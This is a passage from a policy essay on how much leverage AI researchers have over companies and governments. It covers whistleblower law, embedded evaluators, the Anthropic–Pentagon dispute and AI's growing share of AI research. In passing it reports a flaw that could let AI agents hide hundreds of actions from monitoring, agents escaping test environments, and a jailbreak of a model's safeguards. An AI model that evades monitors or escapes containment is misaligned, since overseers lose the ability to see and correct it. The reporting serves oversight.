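SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model escaping control. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack could have reported it as a catastrophic risk only by arguing that it might do far more harm than it did.

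The law also covers disclosures only to certain people. FindLaw's text of the provision lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. Outside researchers and journalists are not on the list, so the law would not have covered messages to Greenblatt, regardless of their content.

Within those limits, the law deals fairly well with the difficulty of proving retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The penalties are weaker, because the state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for OpenAI. An employee can also sue for damages.

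Legislators removed protection for contractors when they amended the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This matters because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes, but "illusion" is too strong, because the law now protects any employee who tells the state that a company has broken its own published safety framework or made misleading claims about its risks, as long as the employee reasonably believes it.

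California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, might also be receptive to such a report, although the Institute for Law & AI worried that his office had no clear mandate to act unless a company had broken the law. In November the state sued OpenAI, and Bonta cited 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The federal bill would close some of these gaps. It has no threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has for decades protected government employees who disclose "substantial and specific" dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass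 before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The European rules give little protection to a researcher in San Francisco. Anyone who learns of a violation through work can report it to the EU's AI Office, but the protection against retaliation applies only to people whose contracts fall under EU law, according to AIWI. Everyone else has to rely on the office to keep their names confidential.

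### How far embedded evaluators have got

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its unreleased models, could publish some of the evidence that staff must keep secret. METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack, which shook Jacob Coxon days before he resigned, shows how useful this can be. The scientists of 1945 had no independent body to carry such findings between laboratories.

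METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August for a pilot review of its AI monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

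In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In October Anthropic, which had made its pledge first, announced a deal that gives METR staff such access to its offices, hardware and internal tools. The deal excludes some categories of information, including model architectures, which were the subject of the dispute at OpenAI.

OpenAI's own programme, announced on 16 November, offers less than Altman promised. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for the four organisations involved:

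- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

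None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety rules, and none can read its Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

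The restriction on conversations matters most for dissent. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before discussing anything of substance with them. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but a worried employee can't use them as a confidential channel. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

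The terms do give Apollo some independence. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, under which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### Models that never leave the company

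Outsiders can partly judge a released model by using it, but they may still have to take the company's word for its safeguards. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way round the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

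Outsiders do not get even that chance with a model that a company keeps for its own use. Transluce may not publish its results on such models. SB 53 requires large developers to send to the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, according to the law firm Sidley's copy of the bill. Legislators had removed a requirement to publish these risk assessments.

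Employees are among the few people who can judge an internal model, but confidentiality rules restrict what they can reveal. If the strongest models were kept off the market, as some people want, the public would know less about them than it does now. Mint cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had warned executives about security and monitoring before some of the company's agents escaped their test environments. The Times published the report on 29 September, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

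### A bill drafted in private

Confidentiality can also keep staff from challenging their employer's politics. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent danger on roughly the scale of SB 53's threshold and the Commerce Department first persuaded a federal judge in Washington. The bill would require safety frameworks, independent evaluations and whistleblower protections, but it would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

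The last part fit poorly with Anthropic's statement in June that without a strong federal law "states should retain full authority to legislate" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a rival bill in the House. Other critics were much harsher. Wiblin complained partly about the process, arguing that Anthropic had promoted the bill privately, in a way that made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. He gives no evidence that the company hid the text from its employees, and some may have seen it. But an employee who disliked it could hardly have campaigned against a confidential draft.

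Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had been advocating the ideas in public for months. He said that lawmakers had wanted to see the proposals written as a bill, so Anthropic shared a draft with a few congressional offices, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He also pointed out that it would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Zvi, who quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agreed that this was a big improvement.

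It is normal to show a draft to a few legislators before publishing it. Employees could have objected to the June framework, but it did not specify exactly which state powers the company would offer to give up. The atomic scientists were in a similar position, since they could fight the May–Johnson bill only once it reached Congress. Anthropic's staff could object earlier because someone leaked the draft.

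The leak had some effect. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled things better, though he attributed the problem to communication, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state law. When Wiblin responded, the company was offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms, but not to let them halt a model themselves.

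## What can AI researchers do when a government is the user?

When a government buys an AI model, researchers who object to how it may use the model need their employer to refuse the contract or attach conditions. They also need the government to accept that decision rather than buy elsewhere. Google's staff got their employer to refuse in 2018. In 2026 Anthropic's executives insisted on conditions, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers and shut the company out of military work.

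### Project Maven and Google's pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Many Google employees objected when they learned of it. According to press reports in 2018, about 4,000 signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published a set of AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year, as the researcher Alex Turner (2026) recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

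Maven is the clearest case of AI staff changing what their company sold to a government. But it was a tiny part of Google's business, so the company gave up little, and the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

Google's leaders could withdraw the promise they had made, and on 4 February 2025 they removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from the principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the change. He argued that the company needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. By Turner's account, he also told staff that the principles had not changed. Turner objects that Google replaced a list of things it would not do with a test of whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. That is a much weaker promise, because the company can apply the test differently to each contract.

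The protest still had some effect eight years later. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after its employees protested.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already a military supplier when the dispute began. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth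 up to $200 million in July 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

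On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

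Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon had issued its designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

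| Date in 2026 | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| 26 March | Lin grants a preliminary injunction | |
| 8 April | | The judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules the government's actions unlawful | |
| 25 September | | The judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
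| 18 November | | The government opposes a rehearing |

Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities on 13 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired military officers and former judges filed briefs too, so it is hard to say what the employees' brief added in court. Its effect on the Pentagon is better documented. The New York Times reported that the Google employees' signatures made some officials worry that the company might back out of military work again.

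Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company straight after the ban, which it would hardly have done if it suspected sabotage. The majority in Washington accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to make it refuse military tasks. They saw "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the law did not require a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

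The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that an army cannot base its plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That argument would justify buying from another supplier, but it is a weaker justification for Hegseth's original ban, which covered contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic.

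The designation was still in force in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. But a victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin herself wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier.

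Anthropic estimates that it lost billions of dollars, but it has survived the losses. Its stock market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

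Amodei made this refusal himself, much as Stimson had spared Kyoto on his own authority, so Anthropic's researchers did not have to force it on their executives. The researchers seem to have mattered more afterwards, since Curi reports that they complicated the company's later attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

Turner, who worked on AI safety, tried to get Google to refuse the terms that Anthropic had refused. He had begun in January 2026, after federal officers shot two people dead, by trying to end Google's cloud contracts with immigration agencies. He thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but might listen to a few who were very hard to replace. His main hope was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

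The table follows Turner's own account. The last column gives the step at which each attempt seems to have failed.

| Attempt | What happened | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in February to the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud | No reply | Access |
| A request in February to Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, and the AI ethics association he chairs | Russell agreed to try. The association announced a poll of its members but did not hold it or make a statement | Willingness, though the first deadline was only two days away |
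| A petition to Dean with about 250 signatures, and a lunch with him on 17 March | Dean signed the court brief for Anthropic, but did not take up Turner's idea that he lead a review body for government contracts | Probably willingness |
| A 25-page proposal of contract terms and oversight, sent to Hassabis on 1 April | Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff. Their subordinates liked it but said an answer would take months | Timing, and perhaps willingness |
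| A letter in April from over 600 employees asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work | Google signed within days | Timing, and willingness |

Turner could reach senior people more easily than Szilard could. He was an ordinary research scientist, but he had lunch with the chief scientist and got an answer from Hassabis by messaging him directly. The proposal then stalled with the policy staff, somewhat as Szilard's petition had stalled in Stimson's office, and Turner says he never learned why.

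He had less control over timing, because Google negotiated in private. Senior managers told him throughout March that the company would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He learned from a Signal group late on the night of 27 April that it had signed one, and says Google never announced the deal internally.

News reports support the outline of this account. Under the contract, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. In May, a Google spokesperson said the company still believed AI should not be used for those purposes without appropriate human oversight, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Google also said it had been receptive to Turner's ideas.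 Hassabis did pass the proposal on, but Google has not said that anyone finished evaluating it.

The least certain part of Turner's account concerns Dean. Turner does not disclose what he and Dean said at lunch, and he infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign. But Dean may have pressed Pichai and lost, or judged that a threat would fail. Turner thinks the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed terms. Dean could then at most have made Google walk away, and Turner expects that Elon Musk's xAI would have supplied its models anyway. Turner hoped that a refusal by Google as well as Anthropic would embolden other companies. That might have worked before OpenAI signed, but it was unlikely to work by April.

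Turner left in June. Dean followed in August to found a start-up, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and has not publicly linked his departure to the deal. Several other employees said they had resigned over it. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind in protest at its military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. These resignations came after Google had signed the deal, too late for the threat of resigning to prevent it. The April letter was also a weaker protest than the 2018 one, with about 600 signatures in a company of nearly 195,000 people.

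In one case Turner mentions, Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Such a review can work when the project is plainly a weapon, but reviewers can't tell from a general contract for "lawful" uses what they are approving.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said the deal protected the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance that Anthropic had demanded. Turner notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording, though he considers it stronger than Google's.

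The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits on the day it banned Anthropic, which is odd if those limits were as firm as Anthropic's. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's wording left the Pentagon more freedom. But Lin found in her ruling that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", which suggests another explanation.

It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff altered the agreement. They had almost no time to organise between Hegseth's ultimatum and the announcement, and the brief some of them signed in March defended Anthropic without asking OpenAI to change its own contract. A source close to the administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The complaint was about OpenAI's changing positions on regulation, so it is poor evidence that staff had changed its military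 work.

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, to use AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). These agreements were Hegseth's strongest leverage against Anthropic, which controlled its own product but could not stop the Pentagon from using other companies' AI instead. In 1945 the army had only one source of atomic bombs, but the scientists who objected did not control it.

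### What a supplier still controls after delivery

Once the scientists at Los Alamos had handed over the finished bomb, they could not change how it worked or where it fell. An AI company has somewhat more control after delivery, through its contract, the model's training and the supply of new versions.

The contract is the weakest of these, because the supplier may not know when the customer breaks it. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its terms on the military and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Turner writes that Amodei still did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Asking can also make the customer distrust the supplier. Media reports say that Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of its technology in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. The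 Pentagon later cited a query of this kind from an Anthropic executive as a reason to distrust the company. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

Training gives the company more control, since it can teach a model to refuse certain requests wherever the model runs. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. The military got a special version with fewer safeguards. That version's monitoring system scores the risk of each prompt, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's remaining ability to train restrictions into Claude was a security risk. So a restriction that limits what the military can do also gives it a reason to drop the supplier.

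Anthropic says it has no way to switch Claude off remotely, and Lin found this undisputed. The company could still decline to supply newer versions. The appeals court thought that power mattered, because the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". But an old model keeps working for some time. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after talks with the company had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. The government might also try to compel supply. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so no court has ruled on whether he could.

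Putting a model on a classified network creates a separate problem for safety researchers. Google's managers reassured staff that the military would get only "API access", meaning that it could send requests to the model but not possess it. Turner suspects that in practice Google installs servers inside the military's own isolated network, which is plausible because a classified network would be of little use if it sent its traffic back to Google. If he is right, Google's researchers cannot read the model's reasoning for signs of deception, and he doubts that the military has people trained to do it.

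### Proposals for a government-run project

Some people want the government to build advanced AI itself, or to direct the companies that do. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". He was describing a race that private companies were already running, so his remark was less of a proposal than the commission's recommendation.

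The best-known argument for such a project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the two researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published that June, he argued that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He also thought that a technology of such military importance should be under an established chain of command, not subject to a chief executive's whims. He hoped that a secure lead over China would leave time to solve safety problems.

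The argument about chief executives has some merit. Gibbons also worries that a few of them make decisions that could harm millions of people. But she compares their position to the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which many Americans also dislike. Moving the decision from Altman to a president would make it more accountable to voters, but more people wouldn't necessarily share in making it.

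A government project could also end the competition that Amodei and Altman say prevents them from slowing down, at least among American companies. The project's leaders could pause without losing customers or risking an antitrust case. But they might not want to. The commission proposed the programme as a way to race, and Truman's officials went ahead with the hydrogen bomb even though they had no commercial rivals.

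For researchers who object, a government project would bring back several of the conditions of 1945:

- **Clearances.** Someone whom OpenAI dismisses can now work for a competitor. If all the leading work required a clearance, losing it could end a career in the field, as it did for some of the people who signed Szilard's petition.
- **Compartmentalization.** Researchers would probably know less about each other's work, and far less about how the government meant to use it. They could not publish their evidence, and whistleblowers would have to keep to channels approved for secret material.
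- **A military chain of command.** Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms because it was a separate company that owned its model. The director of a government laboratory who did the same would be disobeying an order, and the government could replace him.

The military does not have to run such a project, but civilian control of the Atomic Energy Commission did not stop Truman from overruling its scientific advisers.

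Researchers would have the most influence over a government project before they joined it. The government would need people who now work for private companies. Many of these people are wealthy, and some are foreign citizens who might not get a clearance. Groves faced a milder version of this problem at Los Alamos, where objections from recruits made him drop his plan for a military laboratory.

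## Will AI researchers keep their bargaining power, and how could they use it?

AI researchers can bargain with a company or government only while it needs their work. The Chicago scientists had finished most of their work on the bomb before they objected to its use. AI researchers could lose their bargaining power in a different way, because the models they build are starting to do AI research.

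### Where the comparison with 1945 fails

The most obvious difference from 1945 is that private companies are building advanced AI. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two projects "polar opposites" because the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. The article slightly overrates that understanding, at least at the top, since Wellerstein thinks Truman mistook Hiroshima for a military base. Still, the difference partly favours AI researchers. Officials in 1945 had Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer to explain the bomb to them, so they lost little by ignoring Szilard. Today most of what the public knows about advanced AI and its risks comes from the companies, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out. A legislator therefore has more to gain from a researcher willing to talk than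 those officials had from Szilard.

There is also no declared war now. Officials in 1945 could say that soldiers might die because of a delay, and most of the atomic scientists would have seen a strike in 1943 as helping Hitler. AI researchers who stop work face no accusation that serious. But governments can feel urgency in peacetime too. The United States was not at war in January 1950, when Truman overruled his scientific advisers on the hydrogen bomb because he feared a Soviet one. People who argue against slowing AI development now point to Chinese AI companies in a similar way.

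Rebecca Gibbons, the critic of nuclear analogies, raises a third difference, quoting two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. The harm she fears from AI comes when people misuse a model that a company has already released, whereas a bomb does its damage when a government drops it. Researchers who want to prevent that harm have to prevail in many decisions, but if they lose one, they can still contest the next.

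The decision to use a model internally may matter more than the decision to release it. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes Model 2, an Anthropic model somewhat more capable than the company's best released model, which Anthropic meant to keep for internal use. Objectors to such a model have no launch date to organise around, and the company can use it to build the next one without ever selling it.

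Finally, AI researchers can work for a competitor, while the atomic scientists had no other lawful place to build a bomb. An AI researcher therefore probably has more leverage over one employer than the history of 1945 suggests. That history is a better guide to researchers' leverage over the whole industry, because a competitor that hires a dissenter usually wants the same work done.

These differences make 1945 a poor basis for predicting what will happen with AI. They matter less for the narrower question of when the people who build something can make those in charge change their plans, because a company can depend on its specialists as much as an army can.

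### When a threat to stop work succeeds

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how that dependence affects bargaining. Suppose a group threatens to stop work unless those in charge concede something. Let *p* be the chance that the group carries out its threat, *D* the delay in months if it does, and *C* the delay in months from conceding. The threat succeeds if *p* × *D* > *C*, meaning that refusing would cause a longer delay on average than conceding.

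| Case | *p* | *D* | *p* × *D* | *C* | Does the threat succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists in 1942 | 0.2 | 12 | 2.4 | 1 | Yes |
| Atomic scientists in July 1945 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| AI company that depends on its researchers | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| The same company when AI does much of their work | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 | No |

In the first two rows, the scientists demand that the government demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, which would delay its use by a month. In 1942 few of them would have gone on strike, but losing them might have held up the bomb for a year. Groves did give way to scientists soon afterwards, when he dropped his plan for a military laboratory, though he gave up little by doing so. By July 1945 the scientists' determination hardly mattered, because even if all of them had been certain to walk out, they would have delayed the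 bomb by only 0.2 months, or about six days.

In the third row, the researchers want their company to put off a release by two months. They succeed as long as their leaving would delay the company by more than four months. In the last row, AI systems have taken over enough of the work that their leaving would delay the company by only a month and a half. The researchers would now fail even if they were certain to leave, because 1 × 1.5 is less than 2. If *p* stayed at 0.5, they could win only concessions that would delay the company by less than about three weeks.

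The model has a serious omission, which is persuasion. If researchers convince the executives that a model is dangerous, or simply bad, the executives no longer see a delay as a loss, so *C* falls and can become negative. OpenAI's researchers didn't need a threat to stop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, because their test results gave the executives a reason to stop it too. Meselson, who had nothing to withhold from Nixon, also relied on persuasion.

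It also treats the researchers as united and leaves out what they would lose by striking. It assumes that executives care only about time, although a company about to list its shares might concede a lot to avoid a public walkout, even one that would hardly slow its research. *D* isn't fixed either, since hard bargaining may give a company a reason to try to automate the researchers' work sooner.

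### How much AI research AI already does

The best evidence on whether researchers are becoming easier to replace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Staff from the nonprofit worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure of this figure and would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

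Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain this. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

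The result depends a good deal on METR's analytic choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. The index also favours tasks that are easy to grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. But METR's estimate could also be too low, since automating more research tasks would speed up progress further.

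Anthropic's staff give far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

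A broader survey of 349 technical workers found smaller gains. Their median estimate was that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR doubts even that estimate (METR, *Featured Research*). The survey asked about value separately from speed because people with AI tools may do extra tasks that are quick but would not otherwise have been worth doing (METR, 2026).

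Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using this figure instead of opinions, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that AI coding tools must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done in total. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful if AI wrote most of it, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

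But faster research doesn't necessarily weaken the researchers. Suppose progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and AI doubles what each of them gets done. If half of them leave for a year, the company loses half a year's progress at its current pace, just as it would have without AI, and falls equally far behind a rival with equally good tools. *D* shrinks only when AI can replace the people who leave or let less experienced people do their jobs.

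How Anthropic uses its models therefore matters more here than the doubling. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by doing research on its own. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (quoted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, ETV Bharat, 2026). Something similar seems to be true at OpenAI. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, 2026) cites the company's figure that AI agents do 3.1 days' worth of work for each day its median researcher works. Losing a researcher who directs that much work would set the company back a lot, unless a colleague could direct the same agents equally well.

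So the best AI researchers probably still have most of their bargaining power, and the third row of the table describes them better than the fourth. This could change soon. METR saw some signs that AI would begin to do more research on its own. It found no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

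Forecasters disagree about how long researchers have before AI can do their work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's silence agreement in 2024, now has a baseline scenario in which AI starts to improve itself explosively in 2027. Zvi takes that possibility seriously but thinks people have revised their forecasts too far, and he advises readers to also prepare for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal. But some recent forecasts were too cautious, such as Ryan Greenblatt's that AI would speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

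Anthropic probably knows more than individual employees do about how much it depends on them. It gave METR data on headcount and on which employees were responsible for which progress, which is much of what anyone would need to estimate *D*. A researcher considering a threat to leave has to guess the value of *D*.

If researchers expect to lose bargaining power, they should use it to get things that will last, such as laws or rights written into their employment contracts. These are harder to take back than an executive's favour once the company no longer needs the researchers.

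### Conditions fixed before training

The scientists of 1945 objected after the government had spent nearly all the project's money and had assumed for years that it would use the bomb. AI researchers could try to act earlier. Before a training run starts, they could ask their company to agree on which test results would stop it and who would judge those results. At that point the company has spent little on the model and still needs people to build it.

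The main objection is that a company can change its conditions later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause. A company can also interpret a condition in its own favour. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had less than doubled research speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two, but thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

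METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is trivial, and no estimate of this kind is that precise. When a result is this close to a limit, the outcome depends on who judges it, so researchers should ask for an outside judge as well as a numerical threshold.

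The conditions may also be tied to the wrong milestone. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) complained that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A condition that applied only to full automation would take effect too late to address that acceleration.

Publishing the conditions would help with some of these problems. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticises the White House for showing its framework for AI companies only to the few that had signed up. It quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who argues that rules can restrain companies only if outsiders know them. Employees need published rules too, because they cannot publicly accuse their company of breaking a confidential one. A company could still rewrite published rules, but it would have to do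 so openly, as Anthropic did.

### A channel the company does not control

Szilard's petition went up through the army, whose plans it opposed. AI researchers have a better route when outside evaluators examine the evidence and report it to people other than the executives. METR's *Updates* lists written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate on 30 September 2026 about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents across the industry. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

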